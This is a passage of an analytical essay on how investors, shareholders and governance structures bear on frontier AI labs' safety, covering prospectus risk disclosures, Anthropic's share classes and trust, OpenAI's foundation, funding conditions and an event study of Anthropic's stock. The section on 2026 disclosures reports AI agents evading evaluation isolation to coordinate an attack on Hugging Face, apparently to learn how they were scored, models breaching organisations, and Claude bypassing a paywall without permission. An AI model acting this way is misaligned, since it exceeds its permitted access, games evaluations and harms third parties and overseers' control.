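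In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) argues against commentators who dismiss the extinction warnings as a way to promote the stock. He says the leaders of these companies gave the same warnings before they had companies. He also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. This is good evidence that the warnings are sincere, but it doesn't make them more useful to an investor.

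The case for relying on the prospectus is that the company is legally accountable for its contents. The State of AI, a news site, argues that talk of existential risk used to have few downsides for Anthropic and helped its brand, but that in a prospectus the company makes legal representations to potential investors. Under the US Securities Act, people who buy the shares can recover losses if the document contains an important false statement or a misleading omission, even if they can't prove that the company meant to deceive them. The banks that sell the shares can also be liable unless they investigated with reasonable care.

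But liability does more to improve statements about past events, which a court can check, than vague warnings about risks. Lawyers can easily add such a warning and may regret leaving one out, so the threat of lawsuits encourages long lists of risks. A company can also mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened. In *In re Alphabet* (2021), a US appeals court let shareholders pursue a claim that Google's parent company had done this with a privacy bug it already knew about.

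A prospectus is therefore more reliable than a blog post mainly when it reports incidents, delays and numbers. Blog posts also carry some legal risk. Chakravorti quotes Anthropic's warning that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation."

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) doesn't check whether the safety claims are true. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft to the SEC, which reviewed it before the listing, but the cover of Anthropic's prospectus carries a notice that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document. Investors can compare versions, though, because a company must publish every confidential draft at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to them (AllMind, *Anthropic IPO Preview*). Anthropic's risk section grew from roughly 80 pages in the draft that Reuters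 saw to about 94 in the public filing.

### SpaceX and xAI

SpaceX filed its own prospectus publicly on 20 May 2026 and listed in June. Wang and Soni count about 38 pages of risk factors, even though these had to cover rockets and satellites as well as AI. One of the AI warnings in a version that Reuters saw in April concerned Grok, xAI's chatbot, which had produced sexualised images of real people without their consent. CNA's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* reports that authorities in several countries were investigating, and that SpaceX warned it could lose access to some markets, "which has occurred in the past."

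Investors could learn about this without a prospectus, because the images had spread openly on X, SpaceX's social network. Anyone could also test whether the company had fixed the problem. After xAI announced new restrictions in January, Reuters found in February that Grok still produced such images, and NBC News found the same in April. Outsiders can't check in this way what a model did during an internal test, so the comparison doesn't show which lab is safer. A lab that reports few internal incidents may have had few, or may not have looked hard for them.

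Former staff are another source. According to 凤凰网科技's *SpaceX上市前被起诉* (2026), a Chinese report that cites TechCrunch, the engineer Devin Kim sued xAI and SpaceX days before the listing. He alleges that xAI dismissed him for raising safety concerns, including a fear that Grok would spread information about weapons of mass destruction. Neither company had commented when the report was published. Kim left xAI in September 2025, so his account reached investors about nine months later, too late for anyone who had bought in the meantime.

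### How long investors waited in 2026

The attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, shows how information can get lost at the first step. In July, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation with about 1,200 AI agents that it believed were isolated from one another. METR (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, found that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 agents joined the attack. To METR, the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation was scored.

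Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days after it ended. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. An investor who called OpenAI's managers during those four days could not have learned this from them. OpenAI, METR and the research group Redwood published detailed reports on 26 August.

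Anthropic revealed its own incidents, but more slowly. On 30 July, it disclosed that three of its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). Reuters (2026) reported a fourth incident in September, in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. These are probably the four cases in the prospectus, although NDTV calls those "previously undisclosed".

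| Event | When it happened | When the lab knew | When it became public | Who revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's sexualised images | Late 2025 to early 2026 | By January 2026 | As it happened | The images were visible on X |
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations | From April 2026 | Unclear | 30 July | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July | Hugging Face |
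| Anthropic delays training to improve security | Unclear | At once, as it was Anthropic's decision | 26 October | Anthropic, in its prospectus |

The delays mattered to investors. Anthropic's spring funding round closed after the first faulty test but before the public heard about the tests. Investors in that round could have learned of the breaches only from Anthropic, if Anthropic knew by then. Those who bought shares at the listing were better informed, although they had less than four weeks to read the prospectus. On 25 October, the day before the filing became public, Anthropic also disclosed that Claude had bypassed a paywall without permission to obtain voter counts for the state of Georgia.

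A lab can protect its investors from losses that bad publicity may cause by preventing incidents or by keeping quiet about them. According to NDTV's *Bioweapons, Blackmail, Risks To Humanity In Anthropic's Pre-IPO Warning*, Anthropic warned that worrying behaviour by its models could damage its reputation "regardless of whether such behavior results in actual harm." Legal liability makes silence riskier, but it can't make a lab disclose an incident that nobody there has noticed. A lab that is short of cash has a stronger reason to keep quiet, since bad news could stop it from raising the money it needs.

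### Private access and outside evaluators

Investors who negotiate directly with a lab can ask for unpublished information if they agree to keep it confidential. They still need to know what to ask for and how to judge the answer. Google and Microsoft are probably the best qualified of Anthropic's shareholders, because they build AI models themselves. But they also compete with Anthropic, so Anthropic has a reason to withhold details of its models and tests from them.

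Research written for investors doesn't necessarily cover a lab's safety testing. Before Anthropic's public filing, the investment research firm PitchBook (2026) gave the company a score of 8.0 for "governance optionality" and expected the prospectus to move it to between 5.5 and 8.5. The open questions were about the company's legal form, the founders' control and the future of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body of trustees that elects much of Anthropic's board. The answers affect who could order a pause, but they don't show whether the company's tests would detect a reason for one.

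Evaluators who work inside a lab could check its safety practices. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting evaluators from outside organisations, and Altman pledged the same for OpenAI, as Yeni Şafak (2026) reported in *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic's prospectus still included the commitment. By the day Anthropic listed, OpenAI had evaluators too, though Mowshowitz, in *AI #195*, calls them only "somewhat embedded".

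Such evaluators can see problems as they arise, without relying on a summary from management, but investors benefit only if the evaluators can publish what they find. METR, an outside group, published its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, although not until about six weeks after the event.

A stock market listing also limits what a lab can tell shareholders privately. Under a US rule called Regulation FD, a listed company generally can't give important unpublished information to selected shareholders unless they agree to keep it confidential. If they agree, insider trading law generally prevents them from selling shares because of it. A large shareholder that learned privately that an evaluator had found a serious problem could raise it with management, but couldn't sell its shares without legal risk until the problem was public.

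## Shareholders: votes, conditions on funding, and what they pressed for in two crises

A shareholder who finds a safety problem can raise it with the lab's managers, but they have to listen only if the shareholder has some power over them. At an ordinary company, that power comes from votes. Shareholders elect the board, the board hires and fires the chief executive, and a fund with a few percent of the shares can usually get a meeting. Shareholders in frontier labs mostly lack this power. Founders, a trust or a charitable foundation choose the directors, and investors get a share of the profits but little say.

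Investors without votes can still attach conditions to their money or threaten to invest it elsewhere. Two crises tested this leverage, one when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and the other when Anthropic fell out with the US military in 2026.

### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

Anthropic has five classes of shares, and only Class A, which it sold to the public, carries both a general vote and a claim on profits. A single Class F share has 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. It belongs to Founder LLC, whose members are Anthropic's seven co-founders. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that new share sales can't dilute this majority, and that the founders would keep it even if each gave away 98% of their own shares.

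Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so any four of the seven can decide how the Class F share votes, and Amodei can't control the company alone. If the founders don't reach a majority, the share votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares. If six founders remained and split three to three, outside shareholders could therefore decide the question. The Class F share disappears once fewer than three founders have belonged to Founder LLC for 90 days. The founders also hold about 1.7 billion Class A shares, some as options, which by a rough calculation brings their total vote to around 60%.

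However, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, not the founders, chooses most of the board. The Tech Portal reports that the trust holds the only Class T share, which lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors. The trust acquired this power in stages. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original plan, under which the trust would choose one of five directors, then two, then three. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, so they lose no money if a product is delayed. But they don't run the company, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that they can't dismiss Amodei themselves. They would have to rely on the directors they had chosen.

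If those four directors voted to withhold a profitable model and the founders disagreed, the founders would have at most three allies on the board, and their Class F share gives them no say over the trust's four seats. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, their only recourse would be to overrule the trust together with the employees. Employees other than the founders get Class E shares, which carry votes on only a few matters and no claim on profits.

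Outsiders had worried for years that investors could do the same. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, written before the listing, objected that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust on terms that Anthropic hadn't published. In early October, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) examined the charter then in force and found no such power. Turning the trust's share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent and a large majority of several share classes. But the post presumes that the private trust agreement lets some large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust. If Mowshowitz is right about the new rules, the people best placed to undo the trust's decisions now work at Anthropic.

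Whether the trust would press for safety is a separate question. Its trustees are the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, with one seat empty. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body, not an AI safety body. The board also has a safety and risk committee, but KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* lists its members as the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. They may well be good at asking hard questions, but they depend on the company's staff and outside evaluators to judge the answers.

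### What is left for public shareholders, Amazon and Google

Public shareholders share the remaining 49.9% of the votes with the founders, who also hold Class A shares. Anthropic tells public shareholders in the prospectus that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

Amazon and Google have much more money at stake and even less of a vote. Amazon owns 14.7% of Anthropic after the listing and Google 13.7%, all in Class N shares, according to Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026). These shares get a vote only when their owner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, so Amazon can't gain a vote by holding them. Amazon would own 23.8% if it converted all its notes into shares, but it chose to keep a contractual cap on its ownership. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over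 A Quarter* puts Amazon's stake at about 5% of Amazon's own market value, and each $1 rise in Anthropic's share price is worth about $1.9 billion to Amazon.

They may not have wanted a vote, since a cloud company that controls a leading AI lab risks scrutiny from competition authorities. In November 2024, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority dropped its inquiry into Google's investment because it didn't believe Google had gained material influence over Anthropic.

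Amazon and Google also have influence over Anthropic because they handle many of its sales, which gives them access to its chief executive without a vote. Clubic's *Google et Amazon vont détenir près d'un tiers d'Anthropic* reports that about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first three quarters of 2026 came from customers who bought Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

Venture investors, who buy shares in young companies, gave up more. Before the listing, holders of preferred shares elected one of the seven directors, and loops found that investors gained protection against dilution if this director didn't approve certain issues of new stock. The five share classes after the listing include no preferred stock, so investors no longer elect a director of their own. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reports that Anthropic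 asked its shareholders to approve the founders' voting control. This gave investors a chance to bargain just before a very large listing, but the founders still got their voting majority.

Shares with weak votes have become common. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, who found that 41% of companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Technology companies with several classes also beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years. That may only be because founders can insist on keeping control when investors are eager to own their companies, so it doesn't show that weak votes improve a company.

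### OpenAI's foundation and Musk's SpaceX

The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, controls OpenAI's board, a power that Anthropic divides between its founders and its trust. Since a restructuring on 28 October 2025, the foundation has appointed every director of OpenAI Group, the company that runs the business, and it can remove them at any time. Like Anthropic, OpenAI Group is a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose against its shareholders' financial interests. After the restructuring, the foundation held about 26% of the shares, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest. Microsoft was the largest shareholder but couldn't elect any directors.

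Under the published terms of its contracts with OpenAI, Microsoft can use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any that come after OpenAI reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. A panel of independent experts must confirm any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI. OpenAI also promised to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and Microsoft gave up its right to be offered OpenAI's computing contracts first. These terms protect Microsoft's access to the technology and its sales. The published terms mention safety once, attaching "appropriate safety guardrails" to Microsoft's rights over models built after AGI, and nothing in them lets Microsoft stop a release that it considers dangerous.

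xAI's investors depend on one man, since Musk controls SpaceX. He had about 42% of its shares but 79% of its votes some years before the listing, because his shares carried extra votes. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* contrasts the listing, which concentrated power in Musk, with Anthropic's plan to spread it among seven people. xAI also used to be a public benefit corporation, but CNBC reported in 2025 that it had dropped this status by May 2024. An investor who worries about Grok's safeguards has to persuade Musk or sell.

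### Protection from shareholders works in both directions

The founders of these companies usually defend their control by saying shareholders would want quick profits. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reports that Anthropic wanted to shield its leaders from outside pressure. This could protect safety if investors favour early release, as the indebted owners in the worked example do. But the Class F share also covers resolutions that shareholders put forward. If a pension fund proposed independent tests of every new model, four founders could defeat the resolution even if every outside shareholder voted for it.

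Mark Zuckerberg controls about 61% of Meta's votes, and for years the company resisted shareholders who raised children's safety at its annual meetings. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about children's safety, according to The Straits Times. The shareholders' proposals might not have prevented the harm, since many were only requests for reports. But some shareholders had identified a serious safety problem early, in a case where safety also served long-run profit, and they could not make the company act.

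Votes on AI itself follow a similar pattern. Arjuna Capital, an American investment firm, asked several companies to report on the risk that their generative AI would spread false information. The proposal got about 21% of the vote at Microsoft in December 2023 and between 16% and 18% at both Meta and Alphabet in 2024. Each Microsoft share has one vote, but founders hold most of the votes at Meta and Alphabet, so a 17% result means that roughly two-fifths of the other votes at Meta, and over a third at Alphabet, supported the proposal. That is a large minority but still a minority, and the proposal concerned misinformation, which is a quite different risk from a model helping someone build a weapon or escaping its developer's control.

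Anthropic's new shareholders can't put anything to a vote yet. Under the SEC's rule as it stood in 2025, a shareholder could put a proposal on the company's ballot only after owning at least $25,000 of its shares for a year, or smaller amounts for longer, so people who bought at the listing would have to wait until late 2027. The rule also requires shares that can vote on the proposal, which excludes Amazon and Google. SpaceX is incorporated in Texas, where a 2025 law lets listed companies require anyone submitting a proposal to hold $1 million of shares or 3% of the votes.

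Delaware law also lets shareholders sue a public benefit corporation whose directors fail to balance profit against the public purpose. The plaintiffs must own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. Almost any institutional investor in Anthropic could now meet this threshold, and non-voting shares count towards it. At OpenAI, which is not listed, only a few very large holders could reach 2%. But judges will generally accept a decision by directors who were informed and had no conflict of interest, unless no sensible person could have made it. An investor could also use the law to argue that the board had given safety too much weight.

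### What investors have asked for in return for money

A large investor can negotiate for things that no shareholder vote would give it. Several conditions on the funding of OpenAI and Anthropic have become public.

| Deal | What the money depended on |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's $6.6 billion round, October 2024 | OpenAI becoming a for-profit company within two years, or the money would turn into debt |
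| SoftBank's investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, March 2025 | A completed restructuring by the end of 2025, or the total would fall to $20 billion |
| Amazon's investment in OpenAI, February 2026 | $15 billion at once; a further $35 billion if OpenAI met conditions that reportedly included a stock market listing or AGI |
| Amazon's investment in Anthropic, April 2026 | $5 billion at once; up to $20 billion more, tied to commercial milestones |

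There is good evidence for both conditions on OpenAI's structure. SoftBank published its condition when it announced the deal, and The New York Times reported the October 2024 round's two-year deadline from documents its reporters had seen. No investor in these deals publicly required a test, a security standard, a staffing level for safety work or a right to delay a release. Most investment contracts are private, so such a term could exist. But a lab that had agreed to one would have an obvious reason to advertise it, and no lab has done so.

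Investors wanted the restructuring mainly because OpenAI's old structure capped their profits and gave them few rights. The restructuring also mattered for safety, because under the plan OpenAI published in December 2024, the charity would have given up control of the business. OpenAI withdrew that part in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in the states where OpenAI operates and is incorporated. SoftBank accepted the revised structure and paid in full by the end of the year. So investors evidently didn't need the charity to lose control, as long as their claims became ordinary shares. OpenAI's managers also wanted a company that could raise money more easily, and might have restructured without a deadline from investors.

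Unlike the investors, the attorneys general asked for safety terms. When they allowed the restructuring in October 2025, OpenAI agreed that its directors would consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, in decisions about safety and security. A safety committee of the foundation can require changes to a model or halt its release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but attends the company's board meetings only as an observer, with a right to the same safety information as its directors. Within a year, the foundation also had to have at least two directors, including Kolter, who don't serve on the company's board.

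These commitments are stronger than any that shareholders are known to have obtained from a frontier lab. SoftBank probably helped bring them about unintentionally. Up to $20 billion depended on OpenAI finishing its restructuring by December, so the company had good reason to settle with officials who could have delayed it in court for years. The commitments may not work, however, because most of the foundation's directors can still sit on both boards, and the committee with the power to halt a release has to learn of a reason to do so in time.

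Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI, once had something closer to a formal say over safety. The two companies set up a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to approve powerful models before either company released them. In 2024, The New York Times reported that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its own search engine, Bing, in India without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied using the model and later confirmed it.

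Sometimes the lab sets conditions for its investors. TimesLIVE's *OpenAI tells investors to not invest in five AI startups* reports that OpenAI asked investors in the October 2024 round not to fund Anthropic, xAI, Safe Superintelligence, Perplexity or Glean. Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence present themselves as unusually concerned with safety. An investor who agreed would have less leverage over OpenAI on safety, because it could no longer threaten to move its money to either of them.

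### OpenAI, November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. A charity already controlled the business then, and its directors had no fiduciary duty to investors. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and learned of the decision minutes before the public. The board also removed OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as its chair, and he resigned the same day.

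OpenAI still had cash, but it was counting on money and computing capacity that others could still withhold. Thrive Capital, a venture firm, was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Press reports said that Thrive had not yet paid and had told OpenAI that Altman's departure would affect what it did next. Semafor reported on Saturday that OpenAI had received only part of Microsoft's latest $10 billion investment, much of which was to come as cloud computing.

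On the same Saturday, Forbes reported that investors were discussing a plan in which senior researchers would revolt, Microsoft would withhold its cloud credits, and investors would threaten to sue, all to convince the board that its position was hopeless. Microsoft never publicly threatened to cut off computing power, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, kept saying that the partnership would continue. Late on Sunday, after talks about Altman's return failed, the board appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming company Twitch, as interim chief executive. Within hours, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would start a new AI research group at Microsoft.

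That offer gave the employees another place to work. On Monday more than 700 of about 770 signed a letter saying they might follow Altman to Microsoft unless the board brought him back and resigned. They said Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone at OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed the letter although he had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier. Reuters reported that some investors were looking into legal action. In interviews that day, Nadella said OpenAI's governance had to change.

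By late Tuesday the board had given in. Altman came back, and only one of the four directors who had removed him, Adam D'Angelo, stayed. Microsoft got a non-voting observer seat on the new board, which it gave up in July 2024. The sale of employees' shares went through in early 2024.

The investors clearly pushed for Altman's return, but it is much less clear that they pushed against safety. WilmerHale, a law firm that OpenAI hired to review the episode, concluded in March 2024 that the dismissal came from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost their seats, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If she is right, safety was part of the reason for the distrust, but nobody was arguing that weekend over a particular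 test or release.

The effect on safety was indirect and probably bad. OpenAI's founders had designed a board that could overrule the people who expected to profit, but the first time it tried to remove the chief executive, it lost within five days, and later directors would remember that. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* describes the structure as one Altman had helped create to protect OpenAI from market incentives.

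Pressure from employees may explain the result better than pressure from investors. Nearly all the employees signed the letter, the board never gave them a convincing reason for what it had done, and without researchers an AI company would have been worth little, even to a charity. They could also find work elsewhere, and Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, publicly offered to match their pay. But the two kinds of pressure are hard to separate completely, because the employees held valuable shares that Thrive was about to buy, and Microsoft's offer would have let them leave together and keep working with Altman. The investors had no votes, but they got what they wanted because the employees, whom the board needed most, wanted the same thing.

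TIME reports that Anthropic's investors and customers spent that weekend asking Brian Israel, then the company's general counsel, whether the same could happen there, and whether a board that cared about something besides profit might destroy their investment. He told them it could not happen. Three years later, if Mowshowitz reads the prospectus correctly, Anthropic's founders and employees have a formal power to do roughly what OpenAI's employees did with a letter.

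### Anthropic and the Pentagon, 2026

Anthropic's dispute with the US military is a better test in one respect, because it was about specific limits on what a model may do. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The surveillance limit mainly protects civil liberties, while the weapons limit is a safety practice in the ordinary sense, since Anthropic argued that current models are too unreliable to select and attack targets without a human.

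On Tuesday 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. Amodei publicly refused on Thursday. On Friday, President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth said he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger national security. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon that night. Anthropic received the formal designation the following week and sued on 9 March.

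The contract at issue was worth up to $200 million, a small sum for a company that had just raised $30 billion. The designation was a bigger threat, because it might force defence contractors to stop using Claude and might scare off other customers. Anthropic's executives told the court that the designation could cost the company billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

In early March, Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that some investors were pushing to calm the dispute. Amodei had discussed it with Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and venture firms had been in touch with Anthropic's leaders and with contacts in the Trump administration. Some investors were unhappy with how Amodei had handled the conflict and wanted more diplomacy. They wanted a settlement, but one that kept both of Anthropic's limits would have suited them. No investor is known to have threatened to withdraw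 money or to have publicly demanded that Anthropic accept the Pentagon's terms.

Anthropic kept both limits, but Amodei softened his tone. On 5 March he apologised for a leaked internal message in which he had attacked the administration and OpenAI, and said the company was still talking to the Pentagon. Investors reportedly wanted this, but Anthropic had its own reasons to be polite, because the leak was causing it trouble and it was about to ask a judge for help. The timing is consistent with investors having influenced Amodei's tone, but gives no sign that they influenced his policy.

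Anthropic then raised $65 billion by May, at about two and a half times its February valuation. The company had refused a powerful customer and lost federal business, yet funders were still competing to invest. This is some of the best evidence against the view that funders punish any restraint that costs revenue.

The benefits of Anthropic's restraint may have offset its losses, though. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store the weekend after the refusal, and the dispute strengthened Anthropic's reputation with customers and potential employees who disliked the Pentagon's demands. The cloud companies also limited the damage by continuing to sell Claude to customers outside defence. Investors may also have judged that growth in business sales was worth far more than anything the government could take away. If either explanation is right, they funded Anthropic because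 it was growing fast, and would have done so even if it had set no limits on how Claude could be used.

The litigation is unsettled. The government had relied on two procurement laws, and Anthropic had to challenge the designation in two courts. On 27 August, a federal district court in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company, according to AllMind. In September, a divided panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation. Nolan reports that by 26 October Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case and was warning investors that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however it ended.

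Anthropic was in a much better position to hold out than OpenAI's board had been. It already had the $30 billion, whereas OpenAI was still waiting for Thrive's purchase and most of Microsoft's computing credits. Anthropic's founders and most of its employees were also on the same side, so an unhappy investor had nobody inside the company to work with. Either difference could explain why Anthropic held firm. We therefore can't infer from the Pentagon dispute what its investors would have demanded, or what Amodei would have conceded, if the company had needed their money that month.

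## Whether share prices and valuations respond to safety

Investors who can't outvote Anthropic's founders can still sell their shares. If enough of them sell after a safety failure, or buy after a precaution, the share price moves, and managers may care about that even when no shareholder can dismiss them. Share prices would discipline a lab's safety practices only if they respond to safety news and a change in price costs the lab enough to influence its decisions.

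### What a lower share price costs a lab

The lower a lab's share price, the more of the company it has to sell to raise a given sum. On 27 November 2026, Anthropic's shares closed at $91.88, which valued the company at about $1.23 trillion. Raising $50 billion at that price would have given new investors about 3.9% of the company. After a 15% fall in the price, the same $50 billion would have given them about 4.6%. The extra 0.7 percentage points would be worth billions of dollars, but is unlikely to affect whether the founders delay a model.

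A lab is more exposed to a fall in its share price when it urgently needs money. If it has to raise an amount equal to half its market value, new investors get 33% of the company, or 37% if the price falls by 15% first. Anthropic, by contrast, had just collected the proceeds of its listing and didn't need to sell more shares soon.

The share price also affects staff, because labs pay their researchers partly in shares. An Anthropic employee with 10,000 shares gained about $146,000 on 30 November. A long decline would make competitors' offers more attractive and might lead employees to oppose whatever they blamed for it. At many companies, a low price also attracts a buyer who replaces the managers, but Anthropic's founders have enough votes to prevent that.

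### How an event study works

Share prices change every day for many reasons, so a rise after an announcement doesn't show that the announcement caused it. Economists use event studies to remove the part that the wider market explains. They first establish when investors could have learned the news. Then they take the company's daily returns over a long earlier period, often about 250 trading days, and estimate how the share usually moves with the market. The abnormal return on the day of the news is

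abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

where α is the share's average daily return when the market doesn't move, and β is how strongly it follows the market. If β is 1.5 and the market rises 2%, the share should rise 3% plus α. Anything above or below that is abnormal, and researchers compare it with the share's usual unexplained movements to judge whether it could be chance.

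The method measures only surprises, since investors have already acted on anything they knew. It also can't separate two pieces of company news that arrive on the same day, so researchers average over many events, which tends to cancel out unrelated news.

### Anthropic's shares on 30 November 2026

On the morning of 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Anthropic's shares closed up 15.9%, at $106.45, according to WPXI. The S&P 500 rose 0.65% that day and the Nasdaq Composite, which contains more technology companies, rose 1.45%, according to AskTraders' *Nasdaq Gains on Monday but Wall Street Ends November Lower*. The Philadelphia index of chip makers rose 2.74%.

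Anthropic's history was too short to estimate α and β properly, so the table sets α at zero and assumes two values for β.

| Benchmark | Benchmark's return | Assumed β | Anthropic's abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 0.65% | 1 | 15.2% |
| Nasdaq Composite | 1.45% | 1 | 14.4% |
| Nasdaq Composite | 1.45% | 2 | 13.0% |
| Philadelphia chip index | 2.74% | 2 | 10.4% |

The general market therefore explains little of the rise. An abnormal return of 13% means that investors added about $160 billion to Anthropic's value for reasons specific to Anthropic or to a few similar companies. Alphabet rose 7.35% the same day, and The Straits Times' *Wall Street ends up, led by rebounding Alphabet, other AI stocks* describes a recovery across AI companies after a recent selloff. But Alphabet would be a poor benchmark because it owns about 14% of Anthropic, and Anthropic's rise added roughly $26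 billion to the value of that stake.

The abnormal return is less impressive given how much the share price had already moved. Monday was only the share's seventh day of trading. Webindia123's *Anthropic shares fall nearly 9% to USD 88.65* (2026) reported the fall on its second day. On 23 November it lost another 1.4% while most shares were rising, according to finanzen.at's *Why Anthropic Stock Fell Again* (2026), and the next day it dropped 6.5%. Closing prices imply that it then gained about 1% on 25 November and 11% on 27 November.

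Those five returns have a standard deviation of nearly 8 percentage points. With so few observations, a sixth return would have to differ from their average by more than about 23 points to be unusual by a conventional statistical test. Monday's differed by about 17. The test is crude, because the first days after a listing are rarely typical, but it shows that Monday's return supports few conclusions.

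Other news could also have moved the price. MSCI, which compiles share indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the end of that day, so funds that copy those indexes had to buy the shares. An analyst at GF Securities estimated that Anthropic's annualised revenue could approach $89.1 billion by December, up from $81 billion in October. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%*, an automated report, lists the training delay as bad news for the shares and these two developments as good news.

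Rumours also spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption, which the company hadn't confirmed and some experts doubted, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. On Monday, Reuters reported that Anthropic had found a weakness in encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Security companies' shares jumped, with Cloudflare up 11.9% and Palo Alto Networks up 10.1%, according to 정 (2026), in *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*. Investors evidently took the report seriously, and some may have bought Anthropic shares because the company was able to make such a discovery.

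The timing of the gain is only weak evidence of its cause. EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI's Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026), which mentions the index change, reports that Anthropic was already up more than 3% before the market opened. The shares opened at $96.71, according to *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), so two-thirds of the day's gain came after the open. Amodei's essay was out by the time trading began, so a simple reaction to the delay should have come sooner. But the essay was more than 4,000 words long, and investors may have needed time to assess its legislative proposals.

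Investors may also have known about the delay for a month. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, argues that Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in its October prospectus, and that the company first presented it as a risk to investors and later as safety leadership. The two descriptions are consistent, although the prospectus mentioned only protection against theft, while Amodei also mentioned alignment. If it was the same delay, Anthropic's listing price should already have reflected it. In that case, the new information on 30 November was the exact length, a two-week wait before using new models to build their successors, and the essay's political demands.

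The size of the gain is another reason to doubt that safety explains all of it. Suppose the delay affected Anthropic's value only by reducing the risk of a disaster that would make its shares worthless. For this to raise the price by 13%, investors must have thought the disaster had at least an 11% chance of happening before the delay, and that the delay eliminated this risk. Few people would claim that six weeks of work could do that. The delay might still explain a smaller part of the rise, since each percentage point of reduced risk would be worth over $12 billion.

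Prices over the next few days don't show whether index funds caused the rise. If their buying had pushed the price up temporarily, it should have fallen back once they had finished. Instead, it rose from a close of $111.78 on 2 December to $123.20 during trading the next day, according to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Price Up 8.3%*. But by then investors were expecting Anthropic to join another index, the Nasdaq 100, which Mint's *Anthropic shares jump 10%, extend winning run to 6th day* gives as a reason for the rally. Index buying also doesn't reliably raise prices. SpaceX's shares fell almost 7% on the day they joined the Nasdaq 100, according to The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026).

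### The price of Anthropic's offering

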